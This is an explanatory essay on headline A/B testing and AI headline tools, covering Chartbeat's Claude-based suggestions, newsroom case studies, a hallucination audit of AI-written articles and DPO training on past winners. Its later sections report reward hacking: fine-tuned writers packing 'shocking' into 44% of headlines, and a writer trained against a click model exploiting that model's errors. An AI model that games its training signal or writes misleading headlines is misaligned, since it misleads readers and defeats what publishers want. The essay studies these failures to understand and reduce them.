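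Some evidence suggests that headlines win more clicks by withholding information. Hagar and colleagues found only two individual words useful enough to keep in their final model, "this" and "here", which often point to something the headline hasn't explained, as in "here's why". The words' correlations with success were 0.052 and 0.045. The advantage of "he" and "she" at Upworthy fits this pattern, although those words also appear in headlines that tell a story about a person without withholding anything. An AI system described in *Accelerating Social Science Research via Agentic Hypothesization and Experimentation* (2026) proposed a similar rule, that words such as "secret" and "shocking" make a headline more likely to win.

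Some individual tests favor headlines that reveal more, and others favor headlines that reveal less. Upworthy tested two headlines for a story about a girl choosing between cartoon pictures of children. One ending "But It Still Crushed Me", which revealed almost nothing, had a click-through rate of 1.10%. One that described her pointing first to "the pretty child" and then to "the ugly child" had a rate of 0.85%. A headline about Batman's PTSD also lost to one that withheld his name.

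In another test, a headline that withheld information had the lowest CTR of four. The story was about pranksters who had invented an agency to mock people's attitudes to immigrants. The headline that began "Spoofers Set Up A Fake Agency" and explained the joke had the highest CTR, 0.65%. The lowest, 0.41%, went to one that began "A New Agency Wants To Get Rid Of All Our Favorite Superheroes" and didn't say why. That headline also presented the fake agency as real, so the more accurate headline got more clicks in this test.

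Theories of curiosity may partly explain the mixed results. People are most curious when they know something, but not everything, about a subject, and the headline about 12 minutes and the troops gave them very little information. In a 2021 draft of their paper, Banerjee and Urminsky cite research suggesting that a gap in information attracts people only if they expect to want the answer. They also note that vague messages can seem less credible.

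Whether a headline withholds information is therefore a poor measure of whether it is inaccurate. Such a headline misleads when readers fill the gap with something the story doesn't support, which can't be determined from the wording alone.

### An experiment in correcting headlines

Some of the best evidence against a trade-off between accuracy and interest comes from Rony's University of Maryland dissertation. Rony corrected nine misleading headlines, mostly about health, science and lifestyle. Three corrections supplied missing context, three removed emotional wording and three added a note of uncertainty. For example, "Sleeping with the light on may be harmful to you" became a headline about "moderate light". Another correction deleted the words "Bloody secret revealed" from a headline about lab-grown meat.

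Each of the 399 participants saw three headlines of one type, either all misleading or all corrected. People who saw corrected headlines correctly answered an average of 1.9 of 3 questions about the stories, compared with 0.8 for those who saw misleading ones. All three kinds of correction helped. Perceived credibility rose significantly only when Rony removed emotional wording, but that rise was large.

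Some of the gain in understanding came from how Rony prepared the headlines, trying them on 20 people beforehand and rewording three pairs in which the correction hadn't improved understanding enough. The experiment therefore shows that well-chosen corrections can help readers a great deal, but not how much a typical correction would help.

Engagement did not fall significantly, though Rony measured it with stated choices and intentions, not real clicks on a news site. Participants first picked which of four headlines they would be most likely to click, and later rated how likely they were to read, share or ignore each one.

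That result is weaker than it sounds, partly because the other three headlines in the choice task used the same style as the one being studied, so an emotional headline competed with other emotional headlines. On a real homepage, it might compete with plain headlines and stand out. In a headline test, it would compete directly with its own corrected version.

The experiment was also too small to detect the differences that matter to publishers. With about 200 people in each group, a gap in choices had to be roughly 12 to 14 percentage points for the experiment to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Wording has far smaller effects in live tests.

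Survey choices can also differ a lot from actual clicks. In a survey by Shulman and colleagues, 69% of participants chose simplified Post headlines over unaltered headlines, but only 44% chose the same headlines when they were made more complex. In the Post's live tests, which the researchers also analysed, simplicity barely mattered. The survey's rewrites may have been more extreme, but the contrast is a reason not to substitute a survey for a headline test.

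Rony's results still count against the idea that headlines need misleading wording to interest people. If the misleading versions had been much more attractive, the results should have shown some sign of it. But they would not have revealed a small advantage of the kind that repeated testing could build on.

### What can be inferred about *r*

None of these studies of live tests measured accuracy. Rony measured whether people understood the story correctly, which is close to accuracy, but didn't record real clicks. So the sign of *r* is still unknown, though the studies give some idea of what different values would mean.

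Suppose that being misleading helped a headline about as much as a negative word or an "I" did at Upworthy, so that a misleading variant beat an accurate one 54% to 56% of the time. If one variant in ten misleads, a test of two variants includes exactly one misleading headline 18% of the time and two of them 1% of the time. The chance that the winner misleads is then

0.01 + 0.18 × 0.54 ≈ 10.7%,

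or about 11.1% with the higher figure. Without any advantage it would be 10%. A newsroom that tested 1,000 stories would publish 7 to 11 more misleading headlines than if it had chosen at random. Nobody would notice that from day to day, although it could matter more if a model learned from the winners.

The real advantage could be much larger, because a false claim can make a story sound more important than it is, and counting words would not detect this. The invented headline "Inspectors shut Marsh Lane School" contains no pronoun, no teasing "this" and little emotional language, but it would probably attract more clicks than an accurate headline about a broken boiler.

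There is also reason to think *r* could be negative. Banerjee and Urminsky's draft sets out the standard economic argument that a site has little to gain from misleading repeat visitors, because they will learn to ignore it. The draft also gives the counterargument that people have limited attention and may not punish small inaccuracies.

Robertson and colleagues found that Upworthy's click-through rates fell substantially over time, which may be a sign that readers learn. They suggest that the site's style worked best while it was new, though other things also changed during those years, including the audience. Even if readers had come to distrust the site, its headline tests would not have detected it, because distrust of a whole site lowers the click-through rate of every variant, accurate or not, and a test only compares variants with each other. A misleading headline could therefore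 keep winning tests while the site lost readers.

Researchers could estimate *r* by sampling past tests, finding the full stories and asking people to rate every variant for accuracy without knowing which won. The Washington Post's tests would suit this better than Upworthy's because they involve conventional news articles.

Rating the headlines would be the hard part. In an earlier stage of Rony's project, three researchers judged headlines from 60 articles. At least one of them considered 37 of the headlines misleading, but all three considered only 18 misleading. An estimate of *r* could therefore depend on whether a headline counts as misleading when one person objects or only when everyone does.

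## AI-suggested headlines in newsroom tests

In most of the headline tests that researchers have analysed, people wrote every variant. When a language model suggests the variants, an editor still decides which ones readers see, but has more to choose from and needs less time and less knowledge of the story to choose.

### From the story to the winning headline

Chartbeat has described its tool in the most detail. According to Chartbeat's *Guide to AI Generated Headline Suggestions*, a Chartbeat employee switches the feature on for a site, and the site's administrators then choose which of the staff who already run headline tests can use it. When one of them asks for suggestions, the software puts the article's text, current headline and metadata into a prompt for Claude, Anthropic's language model, along with any headlines that won the site's past tests. In Chartbeat's *In conversation*,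 Elaine Liu, an engineer who helped design the feature, says the prompt has the model act as an editor and follow set steps, such as working out the story's main idea, before it writes.

The user clicks a plus sign beside each suggestion they want to test, and can edit the wording. Chartbeat advises people to review everything the model writes for accuracy. This step is the easiest to skip, because users can add a suggestion with one click without having read the story, and they may work on audience growth rather than as editors.

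After that, the software picks the winner and shows it to all new visitors without staff approval. Staff can stop a test at any time, but Chartbeat warns that editing a variant restarts it. This gives editors a small incentive not to fix a leading headline that overstates the story during a test, because they would lose the results so far.

During development, the model once wrote "murderer" where it should have written "suspect". Liu says that a headline's truthfulness is hard to check automatically, so Chartbeat relied on early customers and its own staff with newsroom experience to do it. The customers also noticed that some headlines focused on minor details, which can give readers the wrong idea of the story even when every word is correct. Chartbeat changed the prompt in response.

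Other vendors sell similar tools. WordPress VIP's *From Beta to Launch* (2025) announced AI-generated variants for Parse.ly's tool, with controls over who may run tests and an alert when a test ends. Upscore's *Live A/B Testing for Publishers* advertises AI suggestions with "humans in the loop". Arc XP's *Introducing the AI Assistant in Composer* (2026) describes an assistant inside a publishing system that revises headlines, tags and search keywords. The assistant labels each change, and the author or editor accepts or rejects it. Because the headline is one of several small changes to approve, it may get less attention than a headline suggestion an editor asked for.

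### Chartbeat's figures for early 2025

Chartbeat used results from January to June 2025 to compare headline tests with and without an AI-assisted variant. The number of AI-assisted headlines had more than doubled, but tests without them still outnumbered tests with them by ten to one.

| Measure | Tests included | AI-assisted | Not AI-assisted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of tests won | Tests with an AI variant | 27% | 26% (original headline) |
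| Average gain in CTR | Winning headlines only | 55% | 50% |
| Average gain in CTR | All tests | 32% | 6% |
| Average gain in engagement | Winning headlines only | 8% | 3% |
| Average gain in engagement | All completed tests | 4% | 1% |
| Average gain in engaged clicks | Winning headlines only | 68% | 54% |
| Average gain in engaged clicks | All completed tests | 38% | 7% |

The first row is close to a tie. Chartbeat would have needed about 20,000 AI-assisted tests for a one-point gap to reach the usual 5% threshold for significance, and it doesn't give the number of tests. The row also leaves out 47% of tests, which presumably either had no winner or were won by another headline written by a person.

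Each test has only one original headline but can have several AI variants, so a tie between the two groups does not mean that the headlines were equally good. If the average test had two AI variants, each variant won about 13.5% of the time, roughly half as often as the original.

A winning AI headline had 1.55 times the click-through rate of the original it replaced, compared with 1.50 times for a winner from an ordinary test. This is a modest relative advantage of about 3%.

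The gap across all tests, 32% against 6%, is much larger and harder to interpret. If a test counts as zero gain when nothing beats the original, an average of 6% means that only about 12% of ordinary tests found a better headline, since 12% of 50% is 6%. In the AI-assisted tests, AI headlines won 27% of the time with an average gain of 55%, which contributes about 15 of the 32 points. The other 17 would have come from variants that people wrote. Chartbeat suggests that AI may prompt teams to try new ideas even when its own headlines lose. The AI-assisted and ordinary tests may also have been different kinds of test from the start.

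The engagement figures are more encouraging and fit a rise in the share of clickers who stay to read. For winning AI headlines, engaged clicks rose to 1.68 times the original's level and all clicks to 1.55 times. The ratio is 1.08, which matches the reported 8%. So the AI winners don't seem to have gained clicks by attracting people who left at once, as the crudest clickbait does. But a headline that misleads people into reading on would produce the same figures.

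### Other explanations for the gain

Readers see headline variants at random, but editors chose which stories got AI-assisted tests, and they may well have asked for help when they were unhappy with the headline they had. Chartbeat measures every gain against the original headline, so a weak original inflates the gain. If an original gets 20% fewer clicks than a typical headline for its story, replacing it with a typical one raises clicks by 25%.

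Tests with AI-suggested headlines probably also had more variants, because a button that writes headlines makes it easy to add them. In the earlier bell-curve model, going from two variants to six more than doubles the winner's average advantage over the original, and the older Chartbeat data that Poynter reported are consistent with this. The extra variants could explain a good part of the gap across all tests, though probably not a fivefold difference on their own.

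The sites may have differed as well. Publishers that adopt a new feature early may have more traffic or more staff working on headlines, and a test on a busy homepage is more likely to produce a clear winner before the story is out of date.

Chartbeat can't be certain which headlines AI wrote. Its software marks a suggestion with a robot icon when the user generates it beside the headline on the page, but users who generate suggestions in the separate dashboard have to paste them in and tick the icon themselves. They also decide whether an edited suggestion still counts as AI-assisted. The comparison group therefore probably includes some AI headlines, including any that staff wrote with ChatGPT and didn't mark. Chartbeat acknowledges that this may limit the accuracy of its numbers, but it also sells the tool and presents the results as evidence of "measurable gains".

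None of the seven comparisons measures accuracy, so a headline that called a suspect a murderer would have improved almost every figure in the AI column if readers clicked on it and stayed.

A fairer comparison would use AI variants on randomly chosen stories and the same number of headlines in every test. Editors could then rate all the headlines for accuracy without knowing where each one came from or how it performed.

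### What newsrooms have reported

Journalists at the Swedish newspaper Aftonbladet had to write two headlines for each article, one for the site and a plainer one for Google's results, and they found the second tedious. *Exploring Communicative AI* (Stenbom, Wiggberg and Norlund, 2023) describes an attempt to automate the search headlines between autumn 2019 and early spring 2020. The researchers trained a model on nearly 3 million articles from Aftonbladet's parent company, Schibsted, and then on 83,317 that already had a search headline. The model wrote five headlines for each of 62 news agency articles, and a search specialist at the newspaper judged whether each headline was fit to publish.

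The specialist approved the model's top-ranked headline for 45% of the articles, and at least one of its five headlines for 61%. The team missed the 80% target by a wide margin, even allowing for the small sample. For about one article in six, the model wrote an acceptable headline but ranked one the specialist rejected first, so a person had to find the better one.

In one rejected set, the original headline said that Sebastian Kurz was back in power in Austria. The model's first choice shortened this to "Sebastian Kurz back in Austria", which suggests that he had been abroad. For a story about a skier who broke a pole during the Tour de Ski, the specialist approved the first choice, but another of the five suggestions said that the skier had broken the Tour de Ski.

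Today's models rarely make such clumsy mistakes, so the percentages are a poor guide to current tools. The interviews are still more relevant. One machine-learning expert on the project doubted that inaccurate search headlines would have done the newspaper much harm, because people had become used to reading untrue things online.

Aftonbladet tried again after setting up an AI team in 2023. The Online News Association's *Case Study* of that team says AI-generated headlines did less well than expected and journalists often thought their own were better, but it gives no click figures. Martin Schori, who led the team, later told News Machines that the promise of AI freeing journalists from boring work was "still disappointing", with exceptions such as transcription.

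At Hearst Newspapers, which owns the San Francisco Chronicle and the Houston Chronicle, staff use a tool called Producer-P that suggests five headlines for a story, along with search titles and notification text. It handles more than 1,000 requests a month. Hearst put it in Slack, the workplace chat program, rather than in the publishing system, so that journalists have to judge each suggestion and copy it across by hand. The Online News Association's *Case Study* of Producer-P reports "no incidents of factual errors" but doesn't describe anyone checking a sample of headlines against their stories. Without such a check, the record covers only errors that somebody noticed and reported. A headline that misleads through emphasis might not count as a factual error.

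Hearst's safeguard also conflicts with the convenience that makes these tools popular. Aftonbladet's team found that tools built into the publishing system did far better than ones that made journalists switch programs. *How dmg media is building an AI ‘foundational layer’ for the newsroom* (Henriksson, 2026) describes Mail iQ, a set of AI tools used at the Daily Mail's publisher. One tool suggests search headlines, tags and web addresses, and the whole US office uses it, along with some UK colleagues. Another checks drafts against the house style guide, and its users mainly want the company to build it into the publishing system.

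People must approve everything Mail iQ suggests. The only timing figures are for its social media tool, which produces more than 300 posts a day. Chris Clemo, the company's director of innovation, said a post used to take about five minutes and now takes less than one. Any check of the post against the article has to fit into that minute. Henriksson's account includes no test results or error counts, so it can't show whether the faster process lets more mistakes through.

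These accounts show that AI suggestions have reached large newsrooms and that publishers want a person to approve them. They contain much less about how well editors' checks work, and none of these publishers reports both how many clicks AI headlines drew and how often those headlines were wrong.

### A randomised experiment at a regional newspaper

*AI in the Newsroom* (Brottrager, 2025) describes a planned experiment that avoids the main weakness of Chartbeat's comparison. Researchers at Johannes Kepler University Linz and the University of Hong Kong registered the experiment in August 2025 with a partner from Styria Media Group, a publisher. Journalists, a language model, and journalists working with a model will each write a version of the same stories from the same scientific sources. A computer will then randomly assign the newspaper's readers to one of five combinations.

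| Headline by | Article by | Share of readers on the site |
|---|---|---|
| Journalist | Journalist | 22% |
| Journalist | AI | 17% |
| Journalist | Journalist with AI | 17% |
| AI | AI | 22% |
| Journalist with AI | Journalist with AI | 22% |

Readers who arrive from outside the site always get the journalist's headline, with one of the three articles.

The main outcomes are clicks and time spent on the article. Readers on the site see the headline before the article, so differences in clicks should reflect who wrote the headline. The researchers can also compare the second and fourth groups, which get the same AI article under different headlines, to see whether an AI headline makes people more or less likely to keep reading.

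The design does not include AI headlines on articles written by journalists, which is the combination that tools like Chartbeat's normally produce. It also measures how AI headlines perform on average, whereas newsrooms use headline tests to pick the best of several.

The researchers expect about 232,700 showings and 53,540 article views, spread over at least 10 articles. That would let them detect changes as small as 2–3% in reading time, but the smallest change they could detect in clicks is about 10%, more than four times the effect of adding a negative word to an Upworthy headline. The results may not apply to crime or politics, because the test could include as few as 10 articles, all based on scientific sources.

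Neither main outcome measures accuracy. The secondary outcomes are in an analysis plan that the registry doesn't make public. The entry was last updated on 9 September 2025, when it listed the experiment as "in development", and it contains no results. Readers were due to start seeing the articles on 14 September, and the study was due to end in August 2027.

### Errors in AI-written articles

The best-known figure on accuracy in AI-assisted news comes from an audit of whole articles. In *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*, Russell, Karpinska and colleagues (2026) collected about 186,000 articles that some 1,500 US newspapers published online in the summer of 2025. Pangram, a program that detects AI-written text, labelled about 9% of them as partly or fully AI-generated. The researchers then checked 100 articles labelled as fully AI-generated and 100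 labelled as human-written for hallucinations, meaning claims that read smoothly but are false or don't match their source. Hallucinations appeared in 41 of the AI-labelled articles and 5 of the human-labelled ones, a ratio of 8.2 to 1.

The difference is too large to be chance, but its size is uncertain. Only five human-written articles contained hallucinations, so the data are compatible with a ratio from about 3 to 20. AI may not account for all of the difference. Russell and colleagues found AI use in 9.3% of articles at papers with a circulation below 100,000, compared with 1.7% at larger papers. The AI group therefore probably included more articles from small newsrooms, which have fewer people to catch mistakes of any kind. The labels are also estimates from a detector, and some of the authors work for the company that makes it. Other researchers, however, have found that the detector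 rarely mistakes human writing for AI.

The 41% figure is the share of articles with at least one hallucination. It doesn't apply to AI-suggested headlines, because an article makes many more claims than a headline. Suppose, for illustration, that each article makes 30 claims and that each claim is equally likely to be wrong, independently of the others. A 41% chance of at least one error per article then means that about 1.7% of claims are wrong, and a headline with a single claim would be wrong at the same rate.

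Even that figure might not apply to headlines, because writing a headline is a different task from writing an article. The typical errors in the audit were invented quotations, wrong statistics and wrong dates, which a model can produce when it has to fill several hundred words. A headline tool has the finished story in its prompt and writes only one line. It is more likely to make the mistakes that Chartbeat and Aftonbladet found, such as choosing a slightly too strong word or leaving out a detail in a way that changes the meaning.

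Errors in an article can also carry over into its headline, because the model bases the headline on the text it is given. If an AI-written version of the Marsh Lane School story included an invented quotation in which an inspector ordered the school to close, the headline "Inspectors shut Marsh Lane School" would match the article but be false. An editor who checked the headline only against the article would not find the error.

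## Training a headline writer on past winners

Chartbeat's tool puts a site's past winners into a prompt, so the language model can imitate them without further training. A publisher with enough old tests can train the model itself on them. The usual method is preference fine-tuning, which trains the model further on pairs of texts labeled to show which is better. Headline tests supply such pairs with little extra work, with readers' clicks as the label.

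### From headline tests to training pairs

Training on past winners still requires deciding which test results to trust. Jung and An, whose model predicts winners but doesn't write headlines, took at most one pair of headlines from each Upworthy test. Both headlines had to appear with the same image and opening paragraph, and their click-through rates had to differ significantly at the 5% level. After leaving out the months with the suspected fault, they had 4,928 pairs for training and 2,892 later ones for testing. About a third of the tests in the later period had no qualifying pair.

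A looser rule gives more pairs, but more of the labels are wrong. The two death-penalty headlines, with 19 and 26 clicks, would fail Jung and An's rule. If a training set included them, their label would have about a one-in-seven chance of marking the weaker headline as the better one. These errors are random, so they mostly slow learning and don't favour any particular style.

Inaccurate winners are a different problem because more data won't average them out. If the false headline "Inspectors shut Marsh Lane School" beat the accurate "Boiler failure shuts Marsh Lane School" in a large test, the label would correctly record that readers clicked on the false one more. The model would then learn to prefer it, even though the training example includes the article that contradicts it.

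### The Bradley–Terry model and DPO

The Bradley–Terry model is a standard statistical model of contests. It gives each headline a score, called its reward, and the chance of winning depends only on the gap between the two scores:

P(*y*<sub>w</sub> beats *y*<sub>l</sub>) = e<sup>*r*(*x*, *y*<sub>w</sub>)</sup> / (e<sup>*r*(*x*, *y*<sub>w</sub>)</sup> + e<sup>*r*(*x*, *y*<sub>l</sub>)</sup>) = σ(*r*(*x*, *y*<sub>w</sub>) − *r*(*x*, *y*<sub>l</sub>)).

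Here *x* is the article, *y*<sub>w</sub> is the winning headline, *y*<sub>l</sub> is the losing one and *r* is the reward (not the correlation *r* of earlier sections). The function σ(*z*) = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−*z*</sup>) turns any number into a probability. Equal rewards give each headline a 50% chance of winning, a gap of 0.16 gives the higher-reward headline 54%, and a gap of 0.47 gives it 61.5%.

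Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to train a language model on such pairs without estimating the rewards separately. Their method, DPO for short, treats the model as a set of probabilities. For an article *x*, the model gives each possible headline *y* a probability π(*y* | *x*). Training starts from a reference model, π<sub>ref</sub>, which usually already knows how to do the task. The aim is to find a new model that maximises

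average reward − β × (KL divergence from π<sub>ref</sub>).

The KL divergence measures how far the new model's probabilities have moved from those of the reference model, and β sets the price of moving. DPO pursues this aim by minimising a loss, a number that training tries to make as small as possible:

loss = −average of log σ(β log [π<sub>θ</sub>(*y*<sub>w</sub> | *x*) / π<sub>ref</sub>(*y*<sub>w</sub> | *x*)] − β log [π<sub>θ</sub>(*y*<sub>l</sub> | *x*) / π<sub>ref</sub>(*y*<sub>l</sub> | *x*)]).

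Here π<sub>θ</sub> is the model being trained, with adjustable parameters θ. The logarithms are natural, and the average is over all training pairs. Each ratio is a headline's probability under the model being trained divided by its probability under the reference model. The loss falls when the winner's ratio rises relative to the loser's, and pairs that the model still ranks incorrectly have more influence on each update.

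Both ratios start at 1, so every pair has a loss of log 2, or 0.69. If training then doubles the winner's probability and halves the loser's, the loss drops to 0.22 when β is 1, which leaves little to gain from further training. When β is 0.1, the loss drops only to 0.63, so training keeps changing the probabilities. A large β therefore keeps the model close to its reference, while a small one lets it move far from it.

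Training needs some restraint, because without it the best strategy is to give the single highest-reward answer every time, as *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) explains. But *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024) shows mathematically that DPO can still over-optimise with this restraint, β, in place. Even when β works as intended, it limits only how far the model moves from its starting point. The loss has no term for faithfulness, so accuracy affects training only to the extent that accurate headlines tend to win or lose.

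### "Shocking" in 44% of headlines

In *Why it Works*, Wang, Sudhir and Zhou (2025) set out to train a headline writer on test results without teaching it clickbait. The newest version of their study, *From What Works to Why It Works*, uses 23,437 headlines from A/B tests in the Upworthy archive, along with article texts the team collected from the web.

Standard fine-tuning raised the share of generated headlines containing the word "shocking" from 0.7% to 43.7%. It also made headlines more hyperbolic and narrowed their vocabulary. Sudhir's slides report a 10 to 25 times increase in clickbait phrases. They also show that the model overused its five most common words, while rarer words, apparently those outside the top 500, were "wiped out".

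The study calls this reward hacking, which means that a model scores well on its training signal in ways that defeat the signal's purpose. Publishers want headlines that suit the story, and in most newsrooms fewer than 44% of stories are shocking. Some of these stories may have been, so a word count can't show how many of the headlines were inaccurate. But readers learn little about a story from a word that appears in nearly half of all headlines.

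### How a small advantage takes over

The mathematics of DPO gives a likely explanation. Rafailov and colleagues start from a known formula for the model that best balances reward against distance from the reference:

π*(*y* | *x*) = π<sub>ref</sub>(*y* | *x*) × e<sup>*r*(*x*, *y*)/β</sup> / *Z*(*x*),

where *Z*(*x*) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose that "shocking" adds the same amount, Δ, to the reward of any headline, and that headlines with and without it are otherwise equally good. Full training then multiplies the odds of the word appearing by e<sup>Δ/β</sup>.

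Going from 0.7% to 43.7% multiplies the odds by about 110, which is e<sup>4.7</sup>. If β were 0.1, a common setting, Δ would be 0.47, and a headline with "shocking" would beat one without it 61.5% of the time. This is only an illustration, because the study may have used a different β. The table shows how often a word that starts in 0.7% of headlines would appear after training, for three win rates and three values of β.

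| How often the word wins | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 54% | 1.0% | 3.4% | 15% |
| 56% | 1.1% | 7.3% | 47% |
| 61.5% | 1.8% | 43% | 99% |

The win rates of 54% and 56% match the advantages of a negative word and of "I", "me" or "my", respectively, in Upworthy's tests. If β is small enough, even advantages of that size can put a word into a large share of headlines.

Choosing winners without training the model on them has a much weaker effect, because a test only selects from existing headlines, while training changes what the model writes for every later story. If "shocking" appeared in 0.7% of variants and won 61.5% of its contests, it would appear in only about 0.9% of the winners of two-variant tests.

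"Shocking" is also easy to reuse because it fits almost any story. Yoko Ono's name may have helped a headline about gas drilling, but it is useless for a story about school heating. A model trained on thousands of unrelated tests can therefore pick up the advantage of "shocking" more easily than the particular details that made each winner work.

Readers might well tire of the word "shocking", but the training data can't show this because Upworthy's readers saw the word when it was fairly rare. DPO learns from a fixed set of old test results, and nobody tests the new headlines on readers during training, so the model gets no signal if a homepage full of "shocking" headlines stops attracting clicks.

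Other language models similarly overuse certain words. *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025) identified words that models use considerably more after learning from human feedback. In an experiment, people preferred texts with more of these words.

By the same arithmetic, training greatly magnifies the relationship between clicks and accuracy, whichever direction it runs in. In the earlier example, a 54% win rate raised the share of misleading headlines from 10% of variants to only 10.7% of winners. Full training with the same advantage and a β of 0.1 would raise it to 36% of the model's headlines. A second round, with that model as the reference and the same advantage, would raise it to 73%. But if misleading variants won only 46% of the time, one round would cut their share from 10% to about 2%.

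Actual drift would probably be slower than this, because whether a headline misleads depends on how it relates to the article, and that is harder to learn from a few thousand clicks than a habit of adding certain words. Exaggeration is the easiest kind of inaccuracy to learn because it needs only a few stock words, such as "shocking", which a model can add without understanding the story.

### Giving the model reasons

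Wang and colleagues' remedy, which they call knowledge-guided alignment, is to tell the model why the winning headlines won. They first give small batches of winning and losing headlines to a language model with strong reasoning ability, which proposes reasons for the results. It might propose, for example, that the winners made readers curious or that they focused on a person.

Many of these guesses will be wrong or true of only a few stories, so the researchers check how each one affects the quality of generated headlines across the whole training set. They then search for the combination of reasons that works best. The chosen reasons form a block of text called *K*. The researchers fine-tune the headline writer with both *K* and the article as input.

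*K* affects which direction the model moves in, and β limits how far it moves. *From What Works to Why It Works* gives examples of reasons a headline might work, including curiosity gaps, a focus on a protagonist, and details relevant to the audience. A model given such reasons has other ways to make a headline appealing, so it should depend less on stock words. Wang and colleagues write that the earlier version of the study bases training on principles that apply across contexts instead of passing patterns in the data.

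The new method reduced clickbait, hyperbole and the loss of vocabulary, although none was an explicit target. It helped most when training data was scarce. In his slides, Sudhir reports much higher engagement performance with 25% of the tests, which could matter to publishers that have run far fewer tests than Upworthy.

Human evaluators preferred its headlines 38% of the time, compared with 31.5% for standard fine-tuning (p < 0.001). The other 30.5% presumably went to ties or a further option. Excluding those, the new method won about 55% of the choices. Earlier coverage of the study reported 44% and about 30%, or about 59% on the same basis. The newer figures come from the paper's revised and retitled version and are the better ones to use. That version's abstract doesn't explain the smaller gap, which could be due to a new evaluation or a change in the method.

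Like survey answers, these preferences may not match clicks, because readers may dislike clickbait and still click on it, as Jung and An point out. If evaluators preferred the new headlines because they contained less clickbait, a live test could favour the old ones. A publisher would need to run that test before concluding that the remedy doesn't reduce traffic.

The researchers also tried penalising clickbait directly. This did not improve every measure at once, and neither did human expertise, a language model's general knowledge or four other systems for generating hypotheses. The penalty may still have reduced clickbait while making something else worse. A model might also learn to avoid the penalised phrases and exaggerate using different ones.

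Neither the abstract nor Sudhir's slides reports a measure of faithfulness. Less hyperbole probably means fewer exaggerated headlines, but the remedy could leave other errors in place. In the Marsh Lane story, a focus on a protagonist could produce the accurate "Head teacher sends 900 pupils home after boiler fails" or the false "Inspectors shut Marsh Lane School". A correct explanation of why headlines win can therefore still lead the model to write a false one. The team had the article texts and could have checked the generated headlines against them.

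### Engagement and slant in New York Times articles

Cheng, Ofek and Yoganarasimhan (2025), in *Balancing Engagement and Polarization*, measured a different side effect of training for engagement, political polarisation. They used 13,508 full articles published by The New York Times between January 2019 and May 2021. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini rated each article from 1 to 10 on how engaging and how politically divisive it was. On about 1,000 articles, its ratings correlated with human ratings at 0.65 for engagement and 0.72 for polarisation.

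Among the original articles, each extra point of engagement was associated with about 1.1 more points of polarisation, even after the researchers adjusted for topic. They then asked GPT-4o mini to make every article more engaging, and average engagement rose from 7.7 to 9.0 while average polarisation rose from 5.5 to 5.9. When they asked for less engaging versions, both averages fell to 3.1.

The researchers turned these rewrites into training pairs, with the more engaging version as the winner. They used the pairs to train Llama-3, the same small open model that LOLA's designers used. They trained it once with ordinary DPO and once with a version that also took polarisation into account. Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash then compared the results with the originals on 983 test articles.

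| Training method | Change in engagement | Change in polarisation |
|---|---|---|
| DPO for engagement only | +2.57 | +1.75 |
| Multi-objective DPO | +2.13 | +0.80 |

Multi-objective DPO gave up about a sixth of the gain in engagement and avoided more than half of the rise in polarisation. It works by training a separate model first, on pairs in which the less polarising version wins. That model supplies a polarisation reward, *r*<sub>P</sub>, which is higher for less polarising text. The main training then uses the loss

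−average of log σ((1/*w*<sub>E</sub>) × [*D* − *w*<sub>P</sub> × (*r*<sub>P</sub>(*x*, *y*<sub>w</sub>) − *r*<sub>P</sub>(*x*, *y*<sub>l</sub>))]).

*D* is the whole expression inside σ in ordinary DPO, and *y*<sub>w</sub> is the more engaging version. The weights *w*<sub>E</sub> and *w*<sub>P</sub> set the importance of engagement and polarisation, and add up to 1.

At the start of training, *D* is zero. With equal weights, if the more engaging version's polarisation reward is one point lower than the other's, the loss for that pair starts at 0.31 instead of 0.69, so training pushes the model towards that version less strongly. If its polarisation reward is one point higher, the loss starts at 1.31 and the push is stronger. The model therefore learns mostly from versions that are engaging without being divisive.

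Raising the weight *w*<sub>P</sub> from 0.1 to 0.9 lowered polarisation by about 0.6 points, but it also lowered engagement by about 1.1. Changing the reference model did more to reduce polarisation. When Cheng and colleagues started from a model trained to write less polarising articles, multi-objective DPO produced versions that were 0.78 points less polarising than the originals and about equally engaging.

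Language models supplied the engagement scores in the main results, and human raters gave similar ones, but neither set of scores measures actual clicks. Jung and An found that an 8-billion-parameter model favoured questions when asked which headline it would click, although questions actually lowered clicks. *Engagement vs. Commitment* (Yan and Miller, 2026) studies readers of a major news platform, using statistical methods designed to isolate the effect of polarising content. MSI's research summary, *The Polarization Trap*, reports that partisan content raised engagement but made readers less willing to pay and more likely to cancel subscriptions. A publisher that trained a headline writer on engagement alone could therefore lose subscribers even if the training raised engagement.

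Slant, however, is different from accuracy. A text is slanted when its choice of facts, emphasis and tone favours one side. "Tax cut saves average family £200" and "Tax cut saves richest families £5,000" lean in different directions, but both could accurately describe the same policy. "Inspectors shut Marsh Lane School" is false but favours no political party. Slant and inaccuracy overlap when a text leaves out so much of one side that readers reach a false conclusion.

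In one of the paper's examples, controlling for slant didn't prevent errors. The original article reported that the White House had plenty of coronavirus tests while the Senate didn't have enough. Multi-objective DPO gave it the headline "Senators Left in the Dark While the White House Shines", which could suggest that nobody had told the senators something. The text of this version also mentions a rapid-testing kit at the House of Representatives, whereas the original, as printed in the paper, mentions one only at the White House. Gemini gave this version the same polarisation score as the original, 6 out of 10. The version from the model trained only for engagement scored 7, and it turned a paraphrase of a historian's views into a direct quotation with different wording.

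Cheng and colleagues checked all 983 generated articles by hand and found signs of hallucination in 3%, which they didn't consider a significant problem. To tell whether training for engagement caused these errors, researchers would need to compare the 3% with the rate in rewrites by a model without that training.

The paper lists accuracy as another goal a publisher could add to the same framework, but it doesn't test this. Multi-objective DPO would need pairs of headlines in which the more accurate one is marked as the winner, and headline tests don't provide them. Someone would have to check each headline against its story and label the more accurate one in each pair, or find a program that could do this reliably.

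## Training a headline writer against predicted clicks

Preference fine-tuning trains the writer only on old tests. A click model can also score headlines that no reader has seen, so developers can generate new headlines with the writer, score them, adjust the writer towards the high-scoring ones and repeat this thousands of times.

The click model learns from logs of what people saw and clicked, and training the headline writer against it then exploits its errors. Suppose stories about a famous singer attract many clicks and their headlines usually name her. The click model may learn that her name raises clicks in any headline. This error would rarely affect predictions for editors' headlines, because editors use her name only when she is in the story. But in training, it would reward the writer for adding her name to unrelated stories.

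A click model can also correctly predict that readers will prefer a false headline. A publisher would then gain clicks by using it, whereas adding the singer's name might gain none. The predicted score does not distinguish between the two cases.

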